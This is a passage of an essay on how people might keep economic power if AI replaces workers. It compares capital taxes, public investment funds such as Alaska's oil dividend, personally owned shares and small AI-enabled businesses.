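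Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that if AI can fully replace workers, inequality will depend on who owns capital and will keep growing, because poorer people will have no wages to save. They therefore want heavy taxes on capital, which would need international cooperation because capital can move abroad. If they are right, a small business protects its owner only to the extent that the business is valuable capital, and many AI-enabled businesses have few assets besides the owner's time.

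Shares and public payments would be expensive as well. A fund that earned 4% a year would need $35 trillion to pay out the $1.4 trillion in the example, more than the country produced in 2023. A tax would have to raise about 5% of GDP. If AI turned those lost wages into profits, the government could replace them only by taking nearly all of the extra profit. People can found businesses without the political agreement that such a tax would need.

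Public payments also make people dependent on the government that pays them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend to help cover a budget deficit, so residents received about $1,000 instead of about $2,000. They could vote against the governor, but they could not get the dividend from anyone else, whereas a founder can switch to another AI model.

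Shares that people own personally are harder to cut, and they don't require their owner to be good at business. But someone with $10,000 of shares in an AI company has practically no influence over it. A public fund with a tenth of the shares would have some influence, although its managers would cast the votes. Drago and Laine's plan includes such a fund.

I think shares, taxes and votes are more likely than new firms to give people collective weight. A vote counts the same whether its holder's business earns $4,500 or $82,000, and a public stake grows with the AI companies instead of competing with them. Unlike dividends, small businesses let people make economic decisions for themselves. Dividends and small businesses can also support each other, as France's reform of unemployment benefits showed. Mohseni's case for acting early applies to public ownership too, because governments could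 get a stake in AI more easily while companies still need workers.
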